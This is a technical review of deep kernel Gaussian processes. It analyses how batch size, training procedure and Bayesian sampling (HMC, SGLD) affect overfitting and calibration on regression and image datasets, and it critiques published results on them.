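| Dataset | Objective: ordinary GP | Objective: full-batch deep kernel | Objective: small-batch SVDKL | Test: ordinary GP | Test: full-batch deep kernel | Test: small-batch SVDKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | −1.66 | 2.47 | 0.47 | −0.33 | −67.55 | −1.12 |
| Energy | −0.07 | 3.01 | 1.21 | 0.15 | −2.63 | 1.22 |
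| Kin40K | 0.14 | 1.41 | 2.62 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.73 |
| Power | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.07 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| Protein | −1.06 | −0.32 | −0.35 | −1.00 | −1.86 | −1.29 |

On Boston, the three models' ranking by training objective is the reverse of their ranking on test data. Their predictions were about equally accurate, with test RMSEs of 0.37, 0.41 and 0.35, so the difference in ranking comes from their error bars. A constant error bar of about 0.035, one-twelfth of the typical test error, would give the full-batch deep kernel its score of −67.55.

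With full batches, the deep kernel had a lower test log likelihood than the plain network on Energy, Power and Protein. On Boston, the network scored −132.41, even lower than the deep kernel. Small batches raised the deep kernel's score on all five datasets. It then scored higher than the small-batch network on every dataset except Protein, and higher than the ordinary GP on three of the five.

On Boston and Energy, the two models differ in objective as well as batch size. The full-batch model maximised the exact marginal likelihood, while SVDKL maximised an ELBO with 100 inducing points. Part of the drop from 2.47 to 0.47 may therefore come from the gap between the ELBO and the marginal likelihood. On the three larger datasets, both versions used an ELBO with 1,000 inducing points, so the objectives are comparable.

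Kin40K is the exception. Small batches gave both the better objective and the better test score there. Ober and colleagues suggest that this is because the dataset has little noise and is easy for a deep model. Another likely reason is that the full-batch run was unfinished. To save computation, they capped full-batch training at 8,000 steps, while 160 passes through Kin40K in batches of 100 take about 57,600. The full-batch model's training score of 1.44 corresponds to an error bar of about 0.09, although its training RMSE was only 0.02. A finished run would have made the error bar much narrower.

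### Three ways to attach a GP to an image network

Images should suit deep kernels better, since kernels on raw pixels work poorly. Ober and colleagues used two image datasets. UTKFace contains 23,708 photographs of faces labelled with age, and they used 20,000 of these to train a model to predict age. CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 small training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. For both datasets, they used ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, modified to produce ten features. A linear layer or a GP with 1,000 inducing points then predicted the age or class from these features.

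They trained the deep kernel in three ways:

- The plain version trains the network and the GP together from random weights.
- The fixed-network version starts from a network that has already learned the task with a linear output layer, freezes it, and fits only the GP.
- The fine-tuned version continues from the fixed-network version and trains everything jointly on the ELBO.

As a control, they also gave the ordinary network extra training, so that more gradient steps alone could not explain a gain from fine-tuning. All the image results are averages over three runs.

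The plain version had trouble learning. On CIFAR-10 it reached 63% test accuracy, compared with 79% for the ordinary network. With 50 features instead of ten, its accuracy stayed at chance, 10%, and its expected calibration error was 0.00, which makes it an example of the useless but perfectly calibrated classifier described earlier.

Starting from a trained network solved this. With batches of 100, the fine-tuned deep kernel matched the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, raised the test log likelihood from −2.05 to −1.13 and lowered the calibration error from 0.18 to 0.15. On misclassified images, the geometric mean probability of the true class was about 1 in 7,100 for the network and 1 in 190 for the deep kernel. Both models were still far too confident when wrong, but the improvement agrees with earlier reports that a GP on top of a trained network helps.

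### Where a score of −48 comes from

On UTKFace, the ordinary network had a test log likelihood of −48.73. A network trained on squared error predicts only a number, so scoring it requires a noise level. In the regression experiments, Ober and colleagues estimated that level from the errors on the training data, and the UTKFace scores fit the same procedure. The network's RMSE was 0.04 on training faces and 0.40 on test faces, in units of the standard deviation of age. With an error bar of 0.04, the expected test score is

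$$-\tfrac12\log(2\pi\cdot 0.04^2)-\frac{0.40^2}{2\cdot 0.04^2} = 2.3-50 = -47.7.$$

The training score of 1.81 implies a slightly smaller noise level, 0.0396, and with that value the result is −48.7.

So the enormous penalty comes from a single number, the noise level. If it were set to 0.40, for example by measuring errors on held-out faces, the same predictions would score −0.50. A model that ignored the photograph and predicted the average age for everyone, with a standard deviation of 1, would score −1.42. Every ten-feature model that Ober and colleagues optimised on the unmodified photographs scored lower than that, including all the deep kernels.

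The same arithmetic shows how little the GP added. The plain deep kernel had a training RMSE of 0.04 and a training score of 1.30, which imply an error bar of about 0.10. If the error bar were also 0.10 on test faces, where the RMSE was 0.40, the test score would be −6.6, close to the reported −6.88. On average, the model's error bars were hardly any wider for new faces than for training faces, though its errors were ten times as large. Feature collapse would have this effect. The model scored better than the network because it had a larger noise level, not because its error bars widened on new inputs.

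### Doubling the batch, or multiplying it by five

If small batches protect against overfitting, larger ones should bring it back. Ober and colleagues repeated the later stages of training with batches of 200 on UTKFace and 500 on CIFAR-10, starting from the same trained networks. On UTKFace, the fine-tuned deep kernel's ELBO rose from 1.03 to 1.43, but its test log likelihood fell from −4.74 to −10.43, although its RMSE on test faces improved slightly, from 0.38 to 0.34. The training scores imply that the error bar shrank from about 0.11 to about 0.07, which accounts for nearly all of the fall in test log likelihood.

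They also repeated the experiments with data augmentation, which adds randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the images to the training set. The table shows the test log likelihood with batches of 100, then with the larger batches.

| Dataset | Fine-tuned deep kernel | Fixed-network deep kernel | Network with extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace | −4.74 → −10.43 | −7.55 → −5.36 | −53.72 → −48.48 |
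| UTKFace, augmented | −0.76 → −1.55 | −0.92 → −0.63 | −1.22 → −2.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | −1.13 → −1.45 | −1.14 → −1.07 | −2.30 → −2.88 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | −0.64 → −0.84 | −0.68 → −0.67 | −0.90 → −1.38 |

Augmentation greatly improved the scores, but in every row the fine-tuned deep kernel still got worse with larger batches, while the fixed-network version did not. Fine-tuning scored better than leaving the network fixed with batches of 100, but worse with larger batches, despite a higher ELBO. Since the fixed-network version optimises only the GP's parameters, the decline must come from training the network's weights on the ELBO.

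The UTKFace result without augmentation shows the largest change of the four but is also the least certain. The standard errors are 1.35 for the score of −4.74 and 2.94 for −10.43, so if the runs are independent, the difference is less than two standard errors. The CIFAR-10 change is much smaller, but its standard error is only about 0.01. Calibration error is less sensitive here, and it stayed at 0.15 on CIFAR-10 without augmentation. The drop in score came from images that the model misclassified, for which the typical probability of the true class fell from 1 in 190 to about 1 in 760.

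Ober and colleagues also conclude that small batches regularise deep kernels more strongly than they do ordinary networks. The regression datasets mostly support this. On Energy, for example, small batches raised the deep kernel's score by 3.85 and the network's by 0.66. But in three of the four rows of image results, the ordinary network lost more from the larger batch than the deep kernel did.

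The paper's claim that a GP output layer can be worse than no Bayesian treatment at all also needs qualifying. With augmentation and large batches, the fine-tuned deep kernel scored below the original networks trained with batches of 100 (−1.55 against −1.03 on faces, and −0.84 against −0.70 on CIFAR-10), but it scored above the networks that received extra training with the same large batches.

### A doubt about the face results

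On UTKFace, an ordinary network with five features had an RMSE of 0.04 on training faces and 0.41 on test faces. A GP fitted to the same frozen features had an RMSE of 0.17 on both, with almost no variation between runs. It is hard to see how a new output layer could cut the test error by more than half while making the training error about four times as large.

One explanation that fits is a change in the split between training and test faces. Suppose the faces were divided at random again after the network's training and before the GP's. About 84% of the faces in each new part would then be ones that the network had already learned, and the RMSE on both parts would be

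$$\sqrt{0.84\times 0.04^2+0.16\times 0.41^2}=0.17.$$

With ten features, the fixed network has an RMSE of 0.31 with a standard error of 0.07. A mixture of affected and unaffected runs would produce these figures, but they don't prove that this happened. If it did, the fixed-network scores on faces are too good, and the fine-tuned runs may also be affected because they continue from the same stage. The Langevin-sampling results on these faces, covered in the next section, include a similar test RMSE of 0.16. CIFAR-10 has a standard test set, so the problem should not arise there, and its smaller effect is better evidence than the headline figure from UTKFace.

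### Is it the noise?

Ober and colleagues favour gradient noise as the explanation, meaning the random difference between the gradient from a small batch and the gradient over all the data. Because batch estimates of the ELBO are unbiased, this noise does not change SVDKL's objective. The overfitted solutions therefore still have a high ELBO, and small batches can help only by changing which solution the optimiser reaches.

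Theory gives one account of how that might happen. Let $L$ be the average loss, $L_b$ the loss on batch $b$ and $\tau$ the learning rate. To a good approximation, plain gradient descent on small batches behaves as if it were minimising

$$L + \frac{\tau}{4}\,\operatorname{mean}_b \lVert\nabla L_b\rVert^2 = L + \frac{\tau}{4}\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2 + \frac{\tau}{4}\,\operatorname{mean}_b\lVert\nabla L_b-\nabla L\rVert^2 .$$

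The last term is large where different batches would move the weights in different directions, so it favours solutions that suit every batch over solutions that are a compromise between them. For random batches it is roughly inversely proportional to the batch size, so increasing the batch size from 100 to 500 removes about four-fifths of it. However, the formula describes plain gradient descent, and the deep kernels here were trained with Adam, which rescales each weight's step.

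Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, tested how much of this depends on randomness. They trained an ordinary ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10, first with batches of 128 and then with all 50,000 images at every step. Small batches gave 95.70% accuracy. Full batches with the same settings gave 75.42%, but 300 passes through the data now meant only 300 steps instead of 117,000. They then changed the full-batch procedure one part at a time:

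- Training for 3,000 steps with a gentler learning-rate schedule gave 87.36%.
- Limiting the length of each step gave 93.85%.
- Adding the penalty on batch gradients explicitly, with a higher learning rate, gave 95.54%.
- Computing that penalty over blocks of 32 images instead of 128 gave 95.68%.

The final full-batch method matches small-batch training, even though it has no noise from random batches. Adding random noise to the full gradient was not enough. One version reached 61.41% accuracy and another 79.25%. For ordinary classifiers, most of the advantage of small batches came from taking more steps and keeping them stable, and an explicit penalty could replace the rest. Geiping and colleagues also saw the full-batch loss spike and recover, much as the deep kernel's marginal likelihood did on the 200 points, so this instability is not specific to GPs. They measured accuracy, though,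 and a method that restores accuracy may not restore calibration.

Their work is a reason to check what else changed when Ober and colleagues enlarged the batch. Ober and colleagues kept the number of gradient steps the same, which is a reasonable way to compare optimisers, but it means that training with larger batches makes more passes through the data. In the joint stage on CIFAR-10, 80 passes with batches of 100 become 400 passes with batches of 500. On Boston, about 6,000 steps make 400 passes with batches of 32 and 6,000 passes with full batches.

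Training the ordinary networks for another 160 passes, with the batch size still at 100, lowered their test log likelihood in all four image settings, for instance from −2.05 to −2.30 on CIFAR-10. Some of the apparent effect of batch size may therefore come from longer training.

Batch size can also affect training through the learning rate and batch normalisation. The learning rate started at 0.001 for every batch size, although the best rate often depends on batch size. ResNet-18 contains batch normalisation, which rescales each image's activations using averages over its batch. An image's features therefore depend slightly on the other images in the batch, and they vary less when the batch is large. Geiping and colleagues avoided this complication by computing the averages over fixed blocks of 128 images in their full-batch runs.

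The Protein dataset offers some evidence that small batches do more than stop the optimiser early. The full-batch and small-batch deep kernels ended with nearly the same ELBO per point (−0.32 and −0.35) and training log likelihood (−0.23 and −0.26), but the small-batch kernel had a much better test log likelihood (−1.29, against −1.86 for full batch). If the small-batch run had merely stopped short of the overfitted solution, it should have fitted the training data clearly less well, so it seems to have found a different solution.

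This evidence comes from one dataset, and the two runs also differed in their number of steps, so the noise explanation is not established. A cleaner test would vary batch size, steps and passes separately, and add the explicit gradient penalty to a full-batch deep kernel. In the experiments, a higher ELBO often went with worse error bars, so one cannot use the ELBO to choose the batch size or to decide when to stop training.

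### Why deep kernels often work anyway

In their 2025 reply, Wilson and colleagues reject the idea that small batches make deep kernels work. They write that full-batch training regularly performs well in regression and classification, even in online learning with small datasets. They cite published applications but give no new comparison of batch sizes. They also describe several ways to train a deep kernel, including keeping a trained network fixed or using it as the starting point for joint training, and say that the best choice depends on the data and the architecture.

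The two positions disagree less than they seem to. The fixed-network version still worked with large batches on CIFAR-10, and it avoided overfitting with full batches on the 5,000 MNIST digits, so we should expect success with full batches when the network is fixed. The dispute is about large networks whose weights are trained for a long time to maximize the marginal likelihood.

Outside evidence confirms that this case fails when data are scarce. In *Guided Deep Kernel Learning*, Achituve, Chechik and Fetaya (2023) trained standard deep kernels on three small datasets, Boston, Energy and Concrete, with a procedure adapted from Ober and colleagues' procedure. The predictions were accurate but the error bars were poor, and on Boston the test log likelihood was about −550. They also trained on between 50 and 800 examples from two high-dimensional regression datasets and from CIFAR-10. The deep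 kernel again overfitted strongly, and in some cases it also predicted much less accurately than the alternatives.

On the full CIFAR-10 training set, the standard deep kernel of Achituve and colleagues reached 95.45% accuracy, a test log likelihood of −0.19 and a calibration error of 0.03. More data surely helps, but Ober and colleagues trained on the same 50,000 images and reached at best 86% accuracy and a log likelihood of −0.64. The network and the training procedure must account for that difference. Achituve and colleagues used a wide residual network and a procedure already tuned for deep kernels on this dataset.

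Part of the improvement follows directly from accuracy, because a classifier that is right on 95% of test images has few chances to be confidently wrong. Even a calibration error of 0.03 is substantial relative to an error rate of 4.6%. If that calibration error is all overconfidence, the model's probabilities imply an error rate of about 1.5%, a third of the true rate.

Lotfi and colleagues compared deep kernels trained on the marginal likelihood with deep kernels trained on a conditional version, which scores the last 10% of the training targets after conditioning on the other 90%. The conditional version gave better predictions when data were few, but the advantage disappeared as the datasets grew. Ober objects that they ran the optimiser for only 100 steps, which in his experience is far too few to reach the optimum of either objective. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about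 those optima. It may be more relevant to ordinary use, since a practitioner who stops training early may never see the overfitting that a longer run would produce.

Small batches do not guarantee good calibration. *DTI-GP*, the drug–protein model, used them explicitly to protect against overfitting. The paper describes its network as relatively small, but the single hidden layer for molecules, with 32,000 inputs and 512 units, has about 16 million weights, or about 70 for each of the 235,625 measured interactions. The model ranked interactions well on test molecules whose chemical scaffolds did not occur in the training data. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.843 (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.851 and 0.751 for two existing methods.

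The model's high predicted probabilities were still too high, despite what its developers call considerable effort, and Monte Carlo dropout did not correct them. High probabilities matter most in drug discovery because chemists choose the candidates with the highest ones for laboratory testing.

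## Sampling the weights: ordinary Gaussian processes, the 200 points again, and images

Small batches change which weights the optimiser finds, but the predictions still come from one setting of the weights. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) draws many settings from the posterior with few approximations, but it needs the whole dataset at every step. Ober and colleagues therefore used HMC only on the 200 points. For images, they used a sampler that needs less computation.

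### HMC step by step

As before, $\theta$ contains all the hyperparameters, including the network's weights. The variances and lengthscales have to be positive, so one samples their logarithms. Each entry gets a prior, typically a Gaussian. The posterior density is then proportional to $\exp F(\theta)$, where

$$F(\theta) = \log p(\mathbf y\mid X,\theta) + \log p(\theta).$$

The first term is the log marginal likelihood, which already averages over functions, so the sampler only has to explore $\theta$. HMC treats $\theta$ as the position of a particle moving over a surface of height $-F(\theta)$. One iteration has three steps:

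1. Draw a random momentum $\mathbf m$ from a standard Gaussian, with one number for each entry of $\theta$.
2. Take $L$ leapfrog steps of size $\Delta$. Each one updates the momentum by half a step, the position by a full step and the momentum by another half step:
$$\mathbf m \leftarrow \mathbf m + \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla F(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \Delta\,\mathbf m, \qquad \mathbf m \leftarrow \mathbf m + \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla F(\theta).$$
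3. Accept the final position $\theta'$, with final momentum $\mathbf m'$, with probability
$$\min\Big\{1,\ \exp\big[F(\theta')-F(\theta)+\tfrac12\lVert\mathbf m\rVert^2-\tfrac12\lVert\mathbf m'\rVert^2\big]\Big\}.$$
Otherwise stay at $\theta$ and count it again as a sample.

Exact motion would keep the total energy $\tfrac12\lVert\mathbf m\rVert^2-F(\theta)$ constant, and the sampler would accept every proposal. Leapfrog steps conserve it only approximately. If the energy rises by 0.5, the sampler accepts the proposal with probability $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%. Accepting or rejecting proposals this way removes the error that the finite step size would otherwise cause.

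After discarding the early iterations (the burn-in), one keeps $S$ settings $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_S$. Each gives an ordinary GP prediction with a mean $\mu_s$ and a variance $v_s$, and the final prediction is their mixture:

$$p(y_*\mid x_*,\mathcal D)\approx\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^S\mathcal N(y_*;\mu_s,v_s).$$

Its variance includes the disagreement that a single setting leaves out.

Every leapfrog step needs a gradient of the log marginal likelihood. For a deep kernel, computing this gradient takes a forward and a backward pass through the network for all $N$ inputs, plus the factorisation of an $N\times N$ matrix. Doubling $N$ means the factorisation takes eight times as much computation.

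The step size $\Delta$ has to be small enough for the sampler to accept most proposals. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) raised $\Delta$ from 0.00001 to 0.0005 on an image classifier without a GP, and the average acceptance probability fell from 72% to 12.5%. They recommend a trajectory length $L\Delta$ of $\pi/2$ times the prior's standard deviation. For a Gaussian target with that standard deviation, this is a quarter of an oscillation, after which the new position is independent of the old one.

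HMC samples the exact posterior only in the limit of infinitely many iterations, so one has to check for convergence. The usual check runs $M$ chains from different starting points and compares them. If $W$ is the average variance within a chain and $V$ is the variance of the chains' means, then for long chains the diagnostic $\hat R$ is

$$\hat R \approx 1+\frac{M+1}{M}\,\frac{V}{W}.$$

For example, two chains with variance 1, one centred on 0 and the other on 2, have $V=2$ and $\hat R=4$. A value near 1 is consistent with convergence but doesn't prove it, because all the chains may have missed the same region. One can compute $\hat R$ for a weight or a prediction. A second check is to lengthen the burn-in and see whether the quality of the predictions still changes.

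### Ordinary GPs with up to 13 hyperparameters

*Sparse Gaussian Process Hyperparameters* (2022) traces the idea of sampling an ordinary GP's hyperparameters to Williams and Rasmussen in 1996 and Neal in 1998. *Approximate Inference for Fully Bayesian Gaussian Process Regression* (Lalchand and Rasmussen, 2019) compared sampling with optimisation on four datasets. Its kernels had between 6 and 13 hyperparameters, so the comparison shows what averaging over hyperparameters contributes without a large network.

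They used a version of HMC that sets its trajectory length automatically. They ran four chains on each dataset and made predictions from one chain. They also tried two variational approximations, which fit a Gaussian to the posterior of the log hyperparameters by maximising an ELBO. The mean-field version treats the hyperparameters as independent, while the full-rank version models their correlations.

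The table gives the test RMSE (lower is better) and the test log likelihood (higher is better).

| Dataset | Hyperparameters | RMSE: optimised | RMSE: HMC | RMSE: full-rank | Log likelihood: optimised | Log likelihood: HMC | Log likelihood: full-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CO₂ | 11 | 4.23 | 2.37 | 2.56 | −3.03 | −2.53 | −1.99 |
| Airline | 6 | 21.08 | 16.47 | 16.78 | −4.62 | −4.31 | −4.34 |
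| Concrete | 10 | 6.12 | 5.47 | 5.52 | −3.19 | −3.06 | −3.17 |
| Wine | 13 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 | −0.98 | −0.97 | −0.97 |

HMC made the largest difference on CO₂ and Airline, which are time series. Lalchand and Rasmussen trained on the earlier part of each series and tested on the later part, so the models had to extrapolate. They split Concrete and Wine at random, and HMC helped little or not at all on those datasets. This fits the argument that plausible settings give similar predictions near the training data and different ones farther away.

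Much of the gain in log likelihood comes from more accurate predictions. If a model's error bars match its typical error, reducing the RMSE from $r_1$ to $r_2$ raises the log likelihood by $\log(r_1/r_2)$. For HMC, this formula gives gains of 0.58 on CO₂, 0.25 on Airline and 0.11 on Concrete, and the actual gains were 0.50, 0.31 and 0.13. These scores are therefore little evidence that the error bars became better matched to the errors. The evidence for better-matched error bars is a plot of the CO₂ forecasts, in which the sampled intervals contain the later measurements and the optimised ones are too narrow.

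HMC also gave wider intervals than the variational methods, which probably explains why it scored lower on CO₂ despite its smaller error. On the Airline data, several hyperparameters were so poorly determined that Lalchand and Rasmussen centred the priors on the optimised values, which departs from a strict Bayesian treatment because it uses the targets to set the prior.

The variational results are encouraging for small kernels but don't carry over directly to deep ones. A full-rank Gaussian has 104 adjustable numbers for 13 hyperparameters, but would have about 14 million for the 5,356 hyperparameters of the deep kernel used on the 200 points. A mean-field Gaussian would need only 10,712, but it ignores correlations between the weights.

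### HMC on the 200 points

Ober and colleagues sampled all the weights and kernel parameters of the deep kernel that had overfitted these points. They gave each weight a Gaussian prior with variance 1. Each iteration took 20 leapfrog steps of size 0.005. After a burn-in of 10,000 iterations, they ran another 1,000 and kept every tenth setting, 100 in all. The run needed 220,000 gradients, 22 times as many as the optimised fit.

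The jagged curve disappeared. The error bars were narrow where there was data and widened outside it, where they were even wider than the ordinary GP's. On the subsample, where the optimised deep kernel had overfitted more severely, the sampled one still showed no overfitting.

The result shows that the architecture does not force the model to overfit, since the same network and marginal likelihood give a reasonable fit when one averages over the weights. One reason is that a sampler visits regions in proportion to their probability, which depends on volume as well as density. Suppose an overfitted peak has a density $e^{50}$ times that of a broader region but is 1% narrower in each of the 5,352 weight directions. An optimiser would choose the peak because its density is higher, but the peak's volume is smaller by a factor of $0.99^{5352}\approx e^{-54}$, so it holds only about 2% as much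 probability as the broader region.

However, the sampled model had a prior that penalises large weights, while the optimised one had no weight decay, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of sampling from that of the prior. A cleaner test would also optimise the weights under that prior. Ober's point that weight decay does little against over-correlation makes it less likely that the prior explains the whole difference.

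The evidence is again only plots, with no scores on held-out points. The ordinary GP's kernel matches the true one for this dataset, so error bars wider than the GP's outside the data are not necessarily better calibrated.

The sampler's settings also leave doubt about the exact width of the error bars. Its trajectory length was $20\times0.005=0.1$, compared with the 1.57 that Izmailov and colleagues would recommend for this prior. For a weight that the data hardly constrain, successive samples have a correlation of $\cos 0.1=0.995$, so the 1,000 iterations together provide about as much information on that weight's average as 2.5 independent draws. Predictions may settle faster than individual weights, but the error bars outside the data depend on the directions in weight space that the data hardly constrain. Ober and colleagues did not report a comparison between chains, which would have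 shown whether the width was stable.

### Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics

HMC is impractical for 50,000 images, because every leapfrog step and every acceptance test uses the full dataset. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) replaces both with small-batch updates and added noise:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + h\,\hat{\mathbf g} + \sqrt{2h}\,\boldsymbol\xi, \qquad \boldsymbol\xi\sim\mathcal N(0,I).$$

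Here $h$ is the step size and $\hat{\mathbf g}$ is an estimate of $\nabla F(\theta)$ from one batch. The gradient pulls $\theta$ towards probable settings, and the deliberate noise keeps it from settling at a peak. Using a batch adds unwanted noise, but this batch noise is proportional to $h$, while the deliberate noise is proportional to $\sqrt h$. Cutting the step size by a factor of 100 therefore reduces the batch noise 100-fold and the deliberate noise only tenfold. With small enough steps, the batch noise hardly matters and the sampler can skip the acceptance test.

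For a deep kernel, the ELBO replaces the log marginal likelihood, as in SVDKL. Ober and colleagues started from trained networks, fitted the GP's parameters with the network fixed, and then ran SGLD for 200 passes through the data in batches of 100. They discarded the first 100 passes and kept a sample every other pass after that, which gave 50 networks. They sampled an ordinary network in the same way as a control.

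The table compares both with a GP fitted by optimisation to the features of a single fixed network. The network had five features on UTKFace, and the GP was trained in batches of 500 on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and measure | Network, SGLD | Deep kernel, SGLD | Fixed network, optimised GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, test RMSE | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| UTKFace, test log likelihood | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
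| CIFAR-10, test accuracy | 79% | 78% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10, test log likelihood | −1.89 | −1.11 | −1.07 |
| CIFAR-10, log likelihood on misclassified images | −8.78 | −4.94 | −4.73 |
| CIFAR-10, calibration error | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Ober and colleagues conclude that a fully Bayesian deep kernel can prevent overfitting and combine the benefits of networks and GPs, but the results support a weaker conclusion. On CIFAR-10, averaging over 50 networks did no better than one fixed network with an optimised GP. Compared with the jointly trained deep kernel, averaging raised the log likelihood only from −1.13 to −1.11, about one standard error, although the calibration error fell from 0.15 to 0.13. Under SGLD, the deep kernel's log likelihood was 0.78 higher than the plain network's, so the GP layer made a much larger difference than the sampling.

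On UTKFace, the score rises from −48.73 for the optimised network to 0.39 for the sampled one, but most of this gain comes from a larger noise level. The sampled network started with a noise standard deviation of 0.135 (a variance of $e^{-4}$), compared with about 0.04 for the optimised network. Using the larger value with the optimised network's predictions unchanged would have raised its score to −3.3. The rest of the gain comes from the fall in test RMSE from 0.40 to 0.16.

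That fall is hard to attribute to averaging, because the sampler barely moved the weights. Ober and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.00001, divided it by the number of images and reduced it after every pass. Over the whole run, the injected noise would have moved each weight by about 0.0015. Another 160 passes of ordinary training had not reduced the test error.

The suspected change in the split between training and test faces would explain the result. If the sampled network had already learned 84% of its test faces and kept its original errors of 0.04 on those and 0.40 on the rest, its RMSE would be 0.16 and, with the initial noise level, its log likelihood would be 0.36. The reported values are 0.16 and $0.39\pm0.04$. The UTKFace scores are therefore weak evidence for averaging over the weights, although this match doesn't prove that the split changed.

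The CIFAR-10 sampler was also confined to a small region. Its noise would have moved each weight by about 0.015 over the whole run, and by 0.006 while Ober and colleagues were collecting samples. Izmailov and colleagues ran SGLD on the same dataset for 10,000 passes with much larger steps, enough for the noise to move a weight by about 3, or seven times the prior's standard deviation. Their network, a 20-layer residual network without a GP, reached 89.3% accuracy, compared with 83.4% after ordinary training. The short run by Ober and colleagues therefore probably understates how much averaging can help on CIFAR-10, but no comparably long run on their deep kernel exists to test this.

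### What prior should the weights have?

The marginal likelihood and the prior together determine which kernels the sampler visits, and a simple prior on weights can imply a strange prior on kernels. Suppose every weight and bias in the network for the 200 points, which has 100 and 50 hidden units, has a prior variance of 1. At an input of 1, each of the two features then has a prior standard deviation of about 50, because every layer adds up many random terms. Doubling the width of both hidden layers would double this standard deviation. A user who chooses a variance of 1 as a neutral default therefore also chooses a typical distance between features, which depends on the size of the network. Lengthscales can compensate, but only if their own prior allows large values.

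Izmailov and colleagues found the choice of prior less important than this suggests. On CIFAR-10 and IMDB film reviews, every prior variance they tried gave better results than ordinary training. On the reviews, changing from a Gaussian to a heavier-tailed logistic prior lowered the calibration error only from 0.029 to 0.024.

Their explanation is that, with a wide prior, nearly every sampled network is overconfident, but different networks are confident about different answers. For some test images, successive samples gave the true class a probability near 1 and then near 0. If seven networks in ten give it 1 and the other three give it 0, the average is a reasonable 0.7.

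A newer experiment found that the prior had a large effect. Rajpal, Leimkuhler and Jiang (2025), in *Adaptive Stepsizing for Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Bayesian Neural Networks*, sampled the weights of a three-layer network on MNIST digits under two priors. A horseshoe prior, which pushes most weights towards zero but lets a few be large, gave a test log likelihood of −0.086 and a calibration error of 3.6%, compared with −0.192 and 5.7% for a Gaussian prior. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different architectures and samplers, but together they show that one can't assume a default prior is harmless.

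The prior may matter most on unfamiliar inputs. Izmailov and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 models on images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. HMC had the best accuracy on clean images but dropped to 70.9% on the corrupted ones. A single ordinary network scored 71.0%, a deep ensemble (an average over separately trained networks) 77.0%, and SGLD 78.8%. For most weights, the posterior was about as wide as the prior, so the training images had hardly constrained them. These weights may have little effect on clean images but a large effect on corrupted ones, where the predictions would then depend on random draws from the prior.

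This result matters for deep kernels because it shows that more accurate averaging can make predictions worse on new inputs, where it might be expected to help most. Averaging adds the uncertainty implied by the prior, and that prior may suit the new inputs badly. Izmailov and colleagues improved HMC's results on noisy images by sampling from a sharpened posterior, which departs from the stated model. Their networks had no GP layer, and a kernel that assigns corrupted images low similarity to the training images might behave differently.

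### Do the chains agree?

A network's posterior has a huge number of equivalent regions. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their connections, leaves the function unchanged, so every setting of the weights in the network for the 200 points has $100!\times50!$, or about $10^{222}$, equivalent versions. No chain will visit them all, but this doesn't matter for predictions, because they all give the same function. It does affect $\hat R$ for the weights, which can be far above 1 even when two chains give identical predictions.

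Comparing predictions is therefore more useful. In experiments by Izmailov and colleagues, $\hat R$ was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 test images and for 98% on IMDB, but it was very large for some individual weights. They concluded that one long chain represents the posterior's predictions about as well as several shorter ones.

*Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) repeated the comparison on other inputs, using the same architecture. The HMC chains predicted the same class for 90% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images but for fewer than 60% of the images in some other datasets. On images with some types of corruption, the chains' accuracies differed by up to 8%, much more than the variation within a chain. So chains that appear to have converged on ordinary test data can still disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Anyone relying on a sampled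 deep kernel's error bars for such inputs should compare several chains on them.

Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue for wider use of sampling but accept that nobody can guarantee convergence for a large network. They also warn that the standard diagnostics can mislead in both directions. Diagnostics on weights are not very informative because many weight settings are equivalent, and diagnostics on predictions give better results when all the chains have found similar functions. They defend sampling on the practical ground that a sampler only has to give a better approximation than its rivals. They propose starting many chains from separately trained networks, so that together the chains cover more of the posterior.

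### How much bias does SGLD add?

Without an acceptance test, SGLD samples the exact posterior only as its steps shrink towards zero, but researchers often keep the step size fixed. Rajpal and colleagues report that SGLD is very sensitive to the step size and became unstable at large steps in their MNIST test.

Scaling each weight's step separately, as Adam does in optimisation, introduces a different error. A sampler that takes shorter steps in some regions spends too much time there unless a correction term is added, and that term takes a lot of computation. Rajpal and colleagues instead use one step size for all weights, adapt it to the size of the gradient, and reweight the samples to correct for the time spent in each region. Their version improved the log likelihood from −0.086 to −0.080 with the horseshoe prior but made no difference with the Gaussian prior.

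Comparing SGLD with HMC gives a rough idea of SGLD's bias on images. On CIFAR-10, SGLD chose the same class as HMC for 91.5% of test images, while one HMC chain agreed with the other two on 94.0%. On corrupted images, agreement fell to 78.0% for SGLD and 86.0% for the HMC chain. Izmailov and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about the true posterior from SGLD. But SGLD was more accurate than HMC on the corrupted images, so its departure from the posterior may have helped there.

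Sommer and Rügamer reply that step-size bias is rarely the largest error. If the steps are reasonably small, a poor starting point and too few samples cause larger errors. An acceptance test would worsen the shortage of samples, because it would reject so many proposals in a large network. The short SGLD runs by Ober and colleagues fit this argument, since their main weakness was that the sampler hardly moved.

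### What sampling costs

Izmailov and colleagues used HMC as a reference and don't recommend it for practical use. Each CIFAR-10 sample took 70,248 leapfrog steps and about an hour on 512 of Google's specialised AI processors. The full experiment took as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training.

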